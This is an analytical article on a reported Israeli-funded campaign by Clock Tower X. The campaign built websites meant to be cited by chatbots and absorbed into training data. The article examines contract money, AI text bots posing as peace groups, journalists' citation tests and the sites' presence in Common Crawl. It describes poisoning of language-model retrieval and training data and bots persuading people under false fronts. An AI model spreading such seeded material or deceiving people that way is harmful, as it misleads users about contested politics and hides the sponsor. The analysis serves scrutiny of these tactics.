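Two of the claims can be compared with other investigations. The first appears in an article found by Drop Site News, "The Reality Behind Gaza's 'Journalists'", which asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. This resembles a finding by the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, an Israeli research centre, that about 60% of the Gazan media workers killed in the war belonged to Hamas or other armed groups.

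The two claims differ because the Israeli study covers people who were killed, and its result cannot simply be extended to every journalist in Gaza. Having "links" to a group is also a looser test than belonging to one. The centre notes that Hamas and other groups run many media outlets in Gaza, so any such percentage depends on whether those outlets' employees count as members. Under the laws of war, working for such an outlet does not by itself make a journalist a lawful target.

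Forbidden Stories' *Where International Law Goes to Die*, an investigation by an international consortium of journalists, counted about 170 journalists killed by Israeli fire since the war began. It found that Israel had obstructed inquiries into its military's killing of civilians and that killings of journalists went unpunished even when they appeared to be deliberate. *Gazawood*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), examines a related accusation, that Gaza's journalists stage their pictures, which it calls a smear campaign spread by pro-Israel accounts. Neither investigation rules out that some journalists belonged to Hamas. But a general claim about "terror ties" does not rebut their findings, because whether a killing was lawful depends on what that person was doing.

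The second claim is about Hind Rajab, a girl of five or six who died in Gaza City in January 2024 when a car carrying her and six relatives came under fire. Drop Site News, which attributes her killing to the Israeli military, reported that one article on the sites casts doubt on the killing. Al Jazeera, the BBC, the Washington Post and Sky News all published reconstructions. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructs events from images and sound, investigated the killing for Al Jazeera.

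Those accounts have critics outside the Clock Tower network. In *The shape-shifting story of Hind Rajab*, Zlochin argues that they turned a chaotic battlefield tragedy into a story of deliberate execution. He accepts that Hind and her relatives were killed but disputes that the killing was deliberate. A chatbot that confused disputing the intent with doubting the killing could tell a user that Hind's death is in dispute.

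### The attack on Wikipedia

On 2 January 2026 Justorium published an article claiming that Wikipedia's articles on Israel and its war against Hamas "show signs of coordinated bias and manipulation". Poulson reads it as an attempt to force changes to Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide, but he gives no example of Clock Tower X editing Wikipedia.

Wikipedia is an obvious target for anyone trying to influence chatbots, because developers commonly train language models on it and chatbots often retrieve it. A change to one Wikipedia page could affect more answers than hundreds of posts on a site with few links. This may have been the reason for the article, but that is a guess. Israel's supporters had complained about Wikipedia's coverage for years, often without mentioning AI.

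The Washington Examiner saw some irony in so many attacks on foreign influence coming from a network that a foreign state paid for. Parscale told the newspaper it was "not ironic to point out foreign disinformation while working to correct it".

### The turn to Iran

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran in late February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Sludge reported that within days the Clock Tower sites were publishing a coordinated stream of articles supporting it. One said that Iranians were "already seeing in these strikes the possibility of liberation". Another described the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as progress for human rights, and others presented Khamenei's death as the inevitable end of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979.

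The filings show that the firm adapted its coverage of the war to each site's theme. Compassion Pulse had an article on the strikes by 2 March, according to the copy Clock Tower X filed. A week later Cognitura, the site about radicalisation, argued that established activist networks had organised the anti-war protests in American cities. Econora described the attacks on shipping near the Strait of Hormuz as a threat to the world economy. FactSignal listed Iranian threats and drone attacks against the Gulf states.

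Articles published this quickly were better suited to retrieval than to training. They had a better chance of being retrieved for narrow questions, such as who had organised a particular protest, than for broad questions about the war, where they competed with heavy news coverage.

The Washington Examiner found repeated arguments across the network that Iran had provoked the war, that the war was necessary, that it was hurting Russia and China, and that it might bring democracy to Iran. Parscale said the sites were correcting "demonstrably false claims by Iran" and that their facts matched longstanding American policy.

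Truth About Iran, the newest site, also had a mailing list. On 22 April 2026 it sent an email from an Allyvia address telling Americans that China and Russia had been backing Iran, that there are consequences "if you mess with America", and that "this is only the beginning". The copy Clock Tower X filed has the usual statement that the firm was acting for Israel, as well as the word "Convergence", probably the logo of the consultancy that supplied most of the staff.

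## December 2025 to October 2026: how the contract grew to $46.5 million

The $46.5 million that Drop Site News reported in July 2026 covers Clock Tower X's whole campaign for Israel over about fourteen months, including advertising, text messages, polling and paid social media posts as well as the websites. None of the filings reported so far gives a separate cost for the chatbot work.

Clock Tower X's filings with the Justice Department show how the contract grew. Some of the figures are amounts Havas agreed to pay, and one is an amount Clock Tower X had received.

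| Filing | What it records | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Contract to the end of December | $6 million |
| 26 December 2025 | Updated contract | $9 million |
| May 2026 | Money received from Havas | More than $15 million |
| 7 June 2026 | Payments scheduled for April to October | $31.5 million |

### From $6 million to $15 million

Havas first agreed to pay $1.5 million a month for four months. Five days before that contract was due to end, Clock Tower X filed an update worth $9 million. Poulson and Sludge both describe this as an increase from $6 million, which would mean Israel added $3 million.

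The Washington Examiner reported that the newer contract provided a lump sum of $6 million and a further $3 million as an "advertising budget". The $6 million could be the original fee, listed again, or it could be new money. If it was new, Israel had agreed to pay $6 million in September and another $9 million in December.

Later receipts fit the second reading better. In May 2026 Clock Tower X reported that it had received over $15 million from Havas, according to *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*, published jointly by The Intercept and Responsible Statecraft. A firm with a single $9 million contract would not normally have received so much, but contracts of $6 million and $9 million would account for nearly all of it. If the second contract covered January to March, that would also explain why the next payment schedule starts in April. This remains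 an inference, because Havas may instead have raised its payments through another change to the contract.

### The June schedule and the total

On 7 June Clock Tower X filed a new agreement with Havas, dated 2 June. It lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each, from April to October 2026, all labelled "Digital Advertising". This was three times the original monthly rate. April and May were already over by 2 June, so the two companies were at least partly documenting an arrangement that had already begun.

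The schedule gives no total, but adding its payments to the money already received produces the reported figure:

7 × $4.5 million = $31.5 million

$31.5 million + $15 million = $46.5 million

Journalists probably arrived at the number this way, but that is an inference. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push*, for example, gives the total without showing a calculation. Clock Tower X had also received "over" $15 million, so using the exact amount would push the total slightly above $46.5 million. If the December contract was a separate one, the agreed sums of $6 million, $9 million and $31.5 million add up to exactly $46.5 million.

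Adding receipts to scheduled payments could also count April's payment twice, though this is unlikely. Clock Tower X filed its statement of receipts in May, and the June schedule starts with April. But foreign agents report their income in six-month periods, and a period that began when the firm registered on 18 September would have ended in mid-March. If the $15 million in receipts did include April's payment, the true total would be about $42 million.

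Some news coverage treated the agreed total as money already paid. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 18 July that Parscale "was paid over $45 million". Only four of the seven scheduled months had begun by then, so Clock Tower X would have received about $33 million if Havas was paying month by month. By contrast, EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* (2026) notes that the schedule does not establish how much was spent.

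Four days before the Journal's report, Time magazine had published a much smaller figure for the contract, $1.5 million a month, according to Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). That was the rate in the original contract, and by July the rate had tripled.

### Where the first $15 million went

Clock Tower X passed $13 million of the first $15 million to other companies. The table lists the recipients for which The Intercept reports amounts.

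| Recipient | Work or type of company | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SparkFire Technologies | AI text messaging | $6 million |
| Portman Road Strategies | Media placement, consulting, polling and advertising | Just under $5 million |
| Salem Media Representatives | Advertising | More than $500,000 |
| Three Tech | Software development | Close to $500,000 |

These four payments total about $12 million, leaving roughly $1 million for everyone else. Clock Tower X kept about $2 million, which would have had to cover its own costs.

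Mike Shields, whose consultancy supplied most of the campaign's staff, also runs Portman Road Strategies. Some of the $5 million may have gone to the people who wrote the websites, although the services listed for Portman Road do not include writing.

Parscale had ties to other recipients of the $13 million too. His AI company, Eyesover, received an unreported amount and shares Clock Tower X's address in Medina. The Intercept links Three Tech to a group of companies he runs in Ohio and Texas.

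The payment to Salem partly explains how Clock Tower X met its obligation to put Israel's messages into Salem's outlets. Salem and Parscale told the Wall Street Journal that the money bought advertising and that they did not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel. Salem's chief executive, David Santrella, said the hosts had built their careers by saying what they think, "not by reading from someone else's script". The advertising accounted for about 3% of the money Clock Tower X had received. There may have been other arrangements, since Salem's vice president for communications was also registered to work on the Israeli contract.

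Clock Tower X's campaign also paid influencers. Three people familiar with the work told Time, according to Ynet, that influencers received suggested wording in private group chats and earned more when their posts reached more people. One influencer, Eyal Yakoby, said he was paid to combat antisemitism online and never to promote a view he did not already hold. The total spent on influencers is unknown.

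Those payments became a political problem for Parscale in June 2026, when several pro-Trump influencers posted nearly identical criticism of Trump's ceasefire agreement with Iran. A senior American official suspected coordination. Parscale told Time that he had never funded or organised any effort to undermine Trump. He acknowledged that the campaign aimed to maintain support for Israel among young conservatives, an aim missing from its official description, "to combat anti-Semitism".

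### The text-message campaign

The largest known payment went to SparkFire, whose software holds text conversations with Americans in the name of supposed peace organisations. SparkFire calls its main service the "flywheel". Its AI sends someone a personalised message, continues the conversation if the person replies, and analyses what they wrote. SparkFire stores the results and uses them to choose what to send that person next.

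In screenshots that recipients shared with The Intercept and Responsible Statecraft, the bots' messages could pass for a sympathetic person's. The bots often sent links to the Clock Tower sites and the campaign's videos. One video, from Allies for Peace, claimed that the story of suffering in Gaza was manufactured.

The websites therefore also gave the bots links to send to people, which is further evidence that Clock Tower X did not build them only to influence chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also makes their low traffic more surprising. If many people had opened the links, most of the sites should have had more than a few hundred visitors a month. Perhaps few people did, or the links led mainly to videos.

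SparkFire advertises a "conversion rate" of 45% for its messaging, which The Intercept takes to mean that the conversations persuaded almost half of the recipients. Marketers also count a reply or a click as a "conversion". Even if SparkFire meant a change of opinion, the figure wouldn't show how much of that change the messages caused without a comparison group. SparkFire says it can reach millions of people, but the number it contacted for Israel is unknown.

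SparkFire, which The Intercept calls an "AI chatbot company", has bots that work for the campaign and send the messages it wants. Its $6 million is not part of the cost of influencing independent chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

### What the chatbot work might have cost

SparkFire and Salem's advertising together took about $6.5 million of the first $15 million. That left at most about $8.5 million for the websites, and the same money also had to cover polling, consulting and other advertising. The websites probably cost far less, because web articles are cheap compared with national advertising. A very large contract could therefore include a small chatbot budget. For example, if Clock Tower X published 500 articles at $1,000 each (both numbers are invented), the total would be $500,000, or about 1% of $46.5 million.

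The "Digital Advertising" label on the June payments does not narrow the range much. If the payments covered only advertising, they would have left nothing for the websites, yet Clock Tower X kept publishing articles through July. At the original contract's maximum price of $2 per thousand impressions, $4.5 million would also buy at least 2.25 billion impressions a month, 45 times the original target.

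The label is more likely a loose name for the whole campaign than a sign that Clock Tower X planned advertising on that scale or accepted higher prices. On the form it filed with the schedule, the firm described the payments as a "monthly fee for services" and the work as "strategic communications, planning, and media services". If the label covers the whole campaign, the chatbot work is somewhere within the $31.5 million, and the schedule gives no way to separate it out.

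Drop Site News accurately wrote that Parscale's firm created the websites "as part of" the $46.5 million contract. Its headline said Israel was paying "millions" to train chatbots, which the filings do not show. The chatbot work may well have cost more than a million dollars, but no published figure confirms it.

### Google's contract and Israel's budget

Israel also had a separate contract with Google worth almost as much. Drop Site News reported in September 2025 that Google was carrying out a $45 million advertising deal with Netanyahu's office, according to Misbar's *Israel Contracts New Firm* (2025). The six-month campaign began in June 2025, three months before Parscale registered Clock Tower X. It ran on YouTube and Display & Video 360, a Google service for buying adverts across websites and apps. Drop Site News described the adverts as propaganda that played down famine in Gaza.

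The two deals are easy to confuse because their totals are similar, and the Wall Street Journal's figure for Parscale was also "over $45 million". Google sold advertising space to the prime minister's office, while Clock Tower X worked for the Foreign Ministry through Havas. Only Clock Tower X's contract is known to have included an attempt to influence chatbots, so adding the two sums together would not show how much Israel spent on AI.

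Both deals were part of a rapid expansion of Israel's spending on public diplomacy, known in Hebrew as *hasbara*. The Foreign Ministry received $150 million for it in 2025, on top of its existing activities. That was more than 20 times the usual amount, according to The Jerusalem Post. The government allocated about $730 million for 2026 in the budget that ministers had presented in December.

The $31.5 million scheduled for April to October is about 4% of the 2026 budget. The full $46.5 million would be about 6%, but that overstates the share because Havas agreed to some of the payments in 2025. Google's six-month campaign was due to end in December 2025, so its cost would fall on the 2026 budget only if Israel paid late.

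Clock Tower X nevertheless had the largest contract the Wall Street Journal found among Israel's American contractors. The newspaper reported that Israel had paid US-based firms at least $50 million and retained at least six of them. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, told the Journal that, based on spending disclosed to the US government, Israel was on track to spend more than any other country on influencing American opinion in 2026.

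If Israel had wanted only to show videos to Americans, it could have relied on another, cheaper contractor. Targeted Communications Global, a Republican-aligned firm that Havas also hired, received $9.9 million, as Responsible Statecraft reported. It spent nearly $2 million of that on adverts on X. Its "Freedom Not Terror" videos gathered more than 224 million views on YouTube, far more than those of Allies for Peace. But views are a poor measure of persuasion, and Clock Tower X also distributed material through many accounts besides Allies for Peace.

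### After October 2026

The last payment on the June schedule was for October 2026. In early December it was still unclear whether Havas had renewed the contract or let it end.

Israel had some reason to let the contract end. Time reported frustration with Parscale in Jerusalem, and a Ynet headline quotes the complaint, "He was supposed to make things better. Things have only gotten worse". Polls gave critics some support. In March 2026 Pew found that 57% of Republicans aged 18 to 49 had an unfavorable view of Israel, up from about half in its earlier surveys. Opinion in this group had therefore worsened by the contract's own measure, "sentiment movement". But national polls cannot isolate the effect of one campaign. The period included a war with Iran, and support might have fallen further without Clock Tower X.

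Israel kept hiring American firms. On 13 October, Starboard, a digital marketing company in Virginia, signed a $500,000 contract for a 120-day "persuasion pilot", according to *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026). Starboard must measure opinion at the start, poll people during the campaign, and calculate a "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", apparently the price of changing one person's mind about Israel. Clock Tower X's original contract had no comparable test for its chatbot work.

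A still smaller project followed in November. Bimot Digital, a Tel Aviv company, registered to train four to six Israeli debaters and film them arguing with Americans on campuses and in other public places. *Israel-Backed Debaters to Film Americans for Viral Videos, FARA Shows* (Kurunç, 2026) gives a budget of $250,000 and a target of 10 million impressions.

Israel arranged both pilots through LDRS Group, an Israeli subsidiary of Stagwell, which also owns SKDK. Clock Tower X had worked through Havas. The change could mean that Israel was testing cheaper replacements for the Havas contracts, or equally that it was adding to them, since it had employed several firms at once from the beginning. Clock Tower X's later six-month statements should show which, because the firm has to report what it received from Havas and when.

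## March to July 2026: journalists test whether chatbots cite the sites

In spring 2026 the Washington Examiner and Axios tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the Clock Tower sites, and both outlets failed. In July Drop Site News got citations from two other chatbots, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The tests do not show how often chatbots cited the sites or whether any answer would have been different without the sites.

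### Two failed attempts

The Washington Examiner tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini in March, a few weeks into the war with Iran, and none of them cited a Clock Tower site. The result is hard to interpret because the newspaper did not publish its prompts or say how many it had tried. Narrow questions adapted from the titles of the sites' own articles would have been a much stronger test than broad questions about whether the war was justified, because the sites were competing with an enormous amount of news coverage on that broader subject.

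Anthropic told the newspaper that Claude relies on outside services to search the web, so its results can vary over time. The sites were also at most five months old at the time. By July they had published many more articles, and news reports about the campaign had named several of the sites, which may have made them easier for search systems to find.

In April, Axios searched ChatGPT for information about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the Clock Tower sites. ChatGPT cited none of the sites. The borrowed language should have helped, since Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited pages more often when their wording closely matched the question. But ChatGPT usually rewrites a question before searching, so the borrowed phrases may never have reached the search system. A new site also has little chance of standing out on this subject.

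Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" and that popular AI systems were incorporating information from the sites into their responses, but it declined to provide data publicly. "Incorporating" might mean that chatbots linked to the sites or that they repeated their claims without linking to them, and nobody outside the team can check either possibility.

The team said that in one of its own tests, it built a simulated AI platform and checked whether the platform drew on the sites. The search company Market Brew, in which Parscale's firm invests, worked on the project. A simulation like this can help a writer choose between two versions of a page. But it is evidence about ChatGPT only if it picks roughly the same pages as ChatGPT, and the team published no comparison of the two.

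Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, claimed less than Parscale's team did. He told Axios it was a misconception that anyone can directly persuade an AI system, and said the work was more about "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of" the conversation. A page can be eligible in this sense without a chatbot ever citing it.

### An ambiguous report in the Wall Street Journal

On 18 July the Wall Street Journal published *Israel’s $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion* by Severns, Dawsey and Andrews (2026). Two Israeli news sites gave contradictory summaries of one passage.

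Ynetnews, Ynet's English edition, reported that "AI bots" had at times shared links to sites such as Allyvia. Most readers would take this to mean public chatbots, because the previous sentence is about Claude and ChatGPT. The Jerusalem Post attributed the links to "Parscale's AI bots", just after describing the campaign's text messages. If the links came from public chatbots, the Journal reported chatbot citations ten days before Drop Site News did, but if they came from Parscale's bots, his software had sent people links to his own websites.

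The second reading is somewhat more likely. The Journal's article opens with the campaign's AI-written text messages, so a later mention of bots could easily refer to the software behind them, which can keep a conversation going for days. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* describes a mother in Alabama who exchanged messages with "John" from "Friends for Peace" for three days in January. Ynetnews's version also appears to have been translated into Hebrew and back, because its quotations differ slightly from the same quotations in The Jerusalem Post. The passage is therefore poor evidence that any independent chatbot cited the sites.

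### Perplexity, Copilot and the question about military cooperation

Drop Site News asked Perplexity, "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" Perplexity replied with one word, "Yes," and listed Allyvia, the Clock Tower site about what the US-Israel alliance does for Americans, as its top source. Microsoft Copilot also cited Clock Tower sites.

This was much better evidence than the team's remark to Axios because it showed that a site with few human visitors could become the leading source for a chatbot's answer about American military policy. A flat "yes" is also a poor answer to a disputed political question, regardless of the source.

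The wording of the question may have helped Allyvia. "Beneficial" and "enhance" both suggest a favorable answer, which Allyvia was built to provide. Many news organisations and research institutes write about military cooperation with Israel, but few publish pages mainly arguing that it benefits the United States. A search based on the question's wording could therefore favor Allyvia more than a search for the costs and benefits of military aid would.

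A simple check is to ask the reverse question, whether closer military cooperation would harm the United States. If Perplexity also answered "yes", the wording probably influenced its answers more than any website did. If it answered "no" and still listed Allyvia first, the wording would be a less likely explanation.

Even then, Allyvia might not be the reason for the answer, and one word is too little to tell. A longer answer might have helped. In January Allyvia published an article, filed as Clock Tower X's *Israel’s Next Step* (2026), which argues that ending American military aid would strengthen the alliance. That argument is less familiar than the general claim that cooperation is useful. If Perplexity had repeated it and listed Allyvia first, it would have been more plausible that the site influenced the answer, unless other listed sources made the same argument.

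The question was also not about Gaza, the subject of Drop Site's headline and one on which Allyvia would face far more competition.

The citations also did not come from the chatbots that Parscale reportedly named as targets. The Jerusalem Post, summarising Time magazine's article, wrote that he had promised to influence how tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini characterised Israel and the war. The spring tests covered those three and found no citations of the sites.

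### Which chatbots named the sponsor

Drop Site News also asked several chatbots for the latest news from PaxPoint, the Clock Tower site about Israel's pursuit of peace. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini flagged the site's connection to Israel, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

A PaxPoint page that Clock Tower X filed on 6 March names the sponsor at the bottom. Perplexity and Copilot may have missed this statement because software that extracts text from web pages often discards menus and footers. They may also have read it and left it out of their answers. Correio do Brasil reported that Perplexity told Drop Site its links let people go to the original text and draw their own conclusions. A user who followed a link to PaxPoint and scrolled to the bottom would find the sponsor, but many people use a chatbot to avoid opening the pages themselves.

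The three chatbots that did identify the sponsor may not have read the footer either. The Washington Examiner had named PaxPoint as part of the network, and Axios had published its web address, so a chatbot that searched for "paxpoint.org" in July could have learned about Israel's role from those articles. A chatbot that reads footers could identify a new site's sponsor on the site's first day, while one that depends on news coverage could do so only after a journalist had written about the site.

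Naming the site in the question also makes this test different from the one about military cooperation. The question directs the chatbot to PaxPoint, so the test cannot show whether the chatbot would have found the site unaided. It also makes the site the subject of the answer, which gives the chatbot an obvious reason to explain who runs it. If someone asks only about military policy and gets an answer based partly on Allyvia, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini might or might not name the sponsor.

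The two chatbots that failed to identify the sponsor were also the two that cited Clock Tower sites. They may do less to screen or check their sources than the other three, which would explain both results. But with only five chatbots tested, the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

### How much a few answers can show

Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot the same question 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and it never cites a Clock Tower site. It would be natural to conclude that the chatbot does not use the sites. But if it actually cited one of them in 10% of its answers, each attempt would still have a 90% chance of producing no citation. The chance of 30 misses in a row would be

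0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

or about 4%. That is unlikely, but not so unlikely that the journalist could confidently rule out a rate close to 10%.

Statisticians commonly treat a rate as compatible with a result if it would produce that result at least 5% of the time. After *n* attempts without a citation, the highest compatible rate *p* is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 30 attempts, it gives 3/30, or 10%, while the exact figure is 9.5%. The table uses the exact solution, rounded to whole numbers.

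| Attempts with no citation | Highest citation rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Axios's one search belongs in the first row. It is good evidence against ChatGPT citing the sites almost every time someone asked that question, but it shows little else. If the Washington Examiner asked each of its three chatbots ten questions, any one of the chatbots could still have been citing the sites about a quarter of the time.

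The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent. Thirty questions asked in a single conversation aren't independent, because the chatbot's earlier searches and answers affect its later ones. Asking thirty different questions once each measures the average rate across all of them, which could hide one narrow question for which the chatbot cites a Clock Tower site every time.

A single citation proves that a chatbot can cite the sites, but it tells us almost as little about how often that happens as a single failure does. If a tester asks a question once and gets a citation, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100% by the same standard. It could be lower still if the tester asked many questions and published the one that worked. A chatbot that cited the sites in only 5% of its answers would have a 64% chance of citing them at least once in 20 attempts. Journalists often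 search for an example in this way, which is reasonable if they want to show that something can happen.

Two honest testers can therefore easily get opposite results, as happened later in 2026 with the Hanover Institute, another Israeli-funded site. Piro, the advertising agency behind the site, reported that chatbots including ChatGPT were drawing on its articles. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* describes similar tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use the site as a source.

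These limits also affect Drop Site's broader conclusion. Drop Site News wrote that the campaign "is working", according to disinformation experts who had reviewed its analysis, and that tens of millions of Americans were "increasingly likely" to receive manipulated answers. The citations support the claim that the sites were reaching some users, but showing an increase would require asking the same chatbots the same questions on at least two dates. The spring tests cannot serve as the earlier measurement because they did not include Perplexity or Copilot. The experts had also reviewed the outlet's count of Clock Tower pages in training data, which is separate evidence from the chatbots' citations.

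### A larger test with a different problem

In October and November 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, ran a larger test. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the conflict between China and Taiwan. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of the responses. If each question got one response, that figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points from chance alone.

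The larger uncertainty is what counts as propaganda. The sources FDD found most often included Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency, and Pravda. Someone who regards Al Jazeera as an ordinary news organisation would get a lower figure from the same answers. A test of the Clock Tower sites avoids this problem because their footers identify them.

FDD also ended every question with the instruction "Cite your sources." Using the same instruction makes the answers easier to compare, but it may also lead a chatbot to search more or add links it would otherwise omit. Few people end their questions that way, so the citation rate for ordinary users could be different. FDD ran the test when the Clock Tower sites were only weeks old, so it is useful here mainly as an example of method. Like the journalists' tests, it measured which sources appeared in the answers but did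 not compare those answers with ones produced without the sources.

### A test that would settle the matter

A better test would start with a fixed list of questions, published before anyone saw the answers. It would include broad questions, such as whether Israel's conduct in Gaza was lawful, and narrow ones of the kind the sites were built to answer. The questions would be worded neutrally, for example "What are the costs and benefits to the United States of military cooperation with Israel?", and none would name a Clock Tower site or borrow its phrases. Each yes-or-no question would also be asked in its opposite form.

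The testers would then ask each chatbot every question at least 100 times, in new conversations with memory of earlier chats switched off. They would spread the attempts over several weeks because search results change from day to day. They would then count the links to calculate a citation rate for each question and chatbot. If a chatbot never cited the sites in 100 attempts at a question, its true rate for that question would probably be below 3%.

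The testers could find out whether the sites changed the answers by asking the same questions with the sites blocked and with them allowed, but the ordinary apps offer no reliable way to do this. Developers can approximate the test through the programming interfaces of some AI companies, including Perplexity and Anthropic, which let them exclude particular websites from searches. However, a chatbot may search differently through such an interface than in its app. The companies themselves could run the test on the actual apps.

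Graders who did not know which condition produced each answer would score the answers on a scale agreed in advance. They might record whether an answer favored closer cooperation, opposed it or took no side, and whether it repeated a claim that appears mainly on the Clock Tower sites. The testers would also need to block an unrelated site that the chatbot cited about equally often, because removing any source can slightly alter an answer. This comparison would show how much of the change was specific to the Clock Tower sites.

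The testers would need more answers to detect a smaller effect. Suppose 40% of Perplexity's answers to the military question were "yes" with the sites blocked and 60% were "yes" with them allowed. About 100 answers in each condition would give the testers a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 in each.

The effect would probably be smaller than that, because a site can influence an answer through search only when the chatbot retrieves it:

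overall change = share of answers in which the site is retrieved × average change in those answers

If Perplexity retrieved Allyvia in 10% of its answers, and this raised the chance of a "yes" in those answers by 20 percentage points, the overall chance would rise by only 2 points. An experiment comparing answers with the site blocked and unblocked would need more than 9,000 of each to detect that rise.

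Testers could get by with fewer answers by splitting the work in two. They would first measure how often the chatbot retrieves a Clock Tower page, then save the search results from those cases and give them to the model many times, with and without the page. Detecting a 20-point change would take only about 100 answers in each condition, and multiplying that change by the retrieval rate would give the overall effect. The first step is harder than counting links because some companies don't show outsiders everything their chatbots retrieve.

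Both methods measure only the influence of retrieval. If a model had already learned something from the Clock Tower sites in training, its answers would reflect that equally whether or not the sites were blocked during a search.

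## July 2026: the search for the sites in training data

Drop Site News also searched the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web many developers use to train AI models, and found pages from the Clock Tower sites. According to the translation in Correio do Brasil, Common Crawl began archiving the sites in early 2026, and Drop Site concluded that the network was successfully infiltrating the chatbots' training data.

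If a model picked up a slant in training, users would have no link to check. But a page in Common Crawl's archive must still pass through several steps before it can influence a model, and Drop Site's analysis covered only the start of that process.

### How Drop Site counted the pages

Common Crawl publishes each monthly archive with an index of the addresses its crawler visited. Anyone can search the index with Amazon Athena, a service for querying very large files. A query for allyvia.org lists the pages the crawler saved from that site in a given month. Repeating the query for every Clock Tower site and every month shows how the network's presence in the archives grew.

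Drop Site had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, run the queries, and its staff checked a sample of the results by hand. The job suits a language model because the queries are simple and other people can repeat them. The hand check would probably have caught any invented pages, but it was less likely to catch pages the queries had missed.

The page count also overstates the number of articles, because the index includes menus, author archives and legal notices. FactSignal's terms for mobile users would count as much as its long article on Gaza. Adding the months together inflates the number further, because Common Crawl classes many of its copies as "revisits", meaning that an earlier archive already had the page. If the crawler saved the same 300 articles every month for six months, the total would be 1,800 copies of 300 articles.

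### A drop in the bucket

Drop Site News acknowledged that the pages were "a drop in the bucket" of Common Crawl's data. The archive closest in time to Drop Site's report holds 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

The sites had published hundreds of articles by July. Suppose, generously, that the June archive held 1,000 of their pages:

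1,000 ÷ 2.10 billion ≈ 0.00005%

That is about one page in two million. The June archive holds an average of about 62 pages per domain, so ten average domains would supply roughly 620. Very large websites raise that average, but a few hundred pages from ten small sites would not be unusual or suggest that Clock Tower X had found a special way to get its pages into the archive.

A site needs some luck or some incoming links to get into a Common Crawl archive. Common Crawl's map of the web, built from its April, May and June 2026 crawls, contains 121.1 million domains, more than three times as many as the June archive drew on. Some of those domains no longer work, but the crawler clearly leaves out many sites each month.

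### From the archive to a model

The table sets out the steps between a saved page and a changed answer, and whether Drop Site's count tested each one.

| Step | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl saves the page | Yes |
| The saved copy contains the article's text | At most for the pages checked by hand |
| A developer uses that month's archive | No |
| The page survives filtering and the removal of duplicates | No |
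| The model learns something from the page | No |
| A chatbot's answers change as a result | No |

The Clock Tower articles would probably do fairly well at the filtering step, because they are long, grammatical and well organised. A filter for websites under EU sanctions would not catch them. A developer could still leave out many of the articles in its final selection, as Olmo 3's developer did with about two thirds of the remaining documents.

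Filtering could also remove the line that identifies the sponsor, because developers often delete footers and passages that appear on many pages. A model could then learn from the article without the disclosure that US law requires.

Timing limits the finding more than filtering does. A model whose training data ends in 2025 can't have learned from pages that Common Crawl first saved in 2026. On Olmo 3's schedule, the first models trained on the early 2026 archives would come out around the end of 2026, months after Drop Site reported that the campaign was working. Large companies may move faster, and their own crawlers may have found the sites as early as October 2025. Even so, many of the models in use in July 2026 had probably not been trained on any Clock Tower pages.

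*Umjetna inteligencija pod pritiskom* (2026), the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz's summary of the investigation, fits the evidence better on this point. It describes the archived pages as a possible long-term influence on models.

### The GPT-3 figure

Drop Site cited GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to show how much the archive matters. According to Correio do Brasil's version, Common Crawl accounts for 80% of the model's training tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

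*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes GPT-3's training data. It distinguishes the text available from the text used in training, because the researchers drew more heavily on sources they considered better.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
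| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 13% | 16% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% |

The 80% figure is therefore about right for the available text but too high for the text used in training. OpenAI used less than half of its Common Crawl text, but went through Wikipedia more than three times, so a passage on Wikipedia had nearly eight times the weight of an equally long passage from Common Crawl. If developers still favor Wikipedia in this way, it is a much more valuable target than Common Crawl for the Clock Tower campaign, which published an article attacking Wikipedia's coverage of Israel.

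OpenAI also threw away most of what it took from Common Crawl, keeping 570 gigabytes from 45 terabytes of compressed text. It chose pages using software that compared each one with examples of writing OpenAI considered good.

These numbers are for GPT-3, an older model. OpenAI no longer publishes the composition of its training data, so they don't show how much of the current ChatGPT's training data came from Common Crawl. The Mozilla Foundation points out that supplying AI companies with training data was never Common Crawl's sole purpose.

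### The 250-document study

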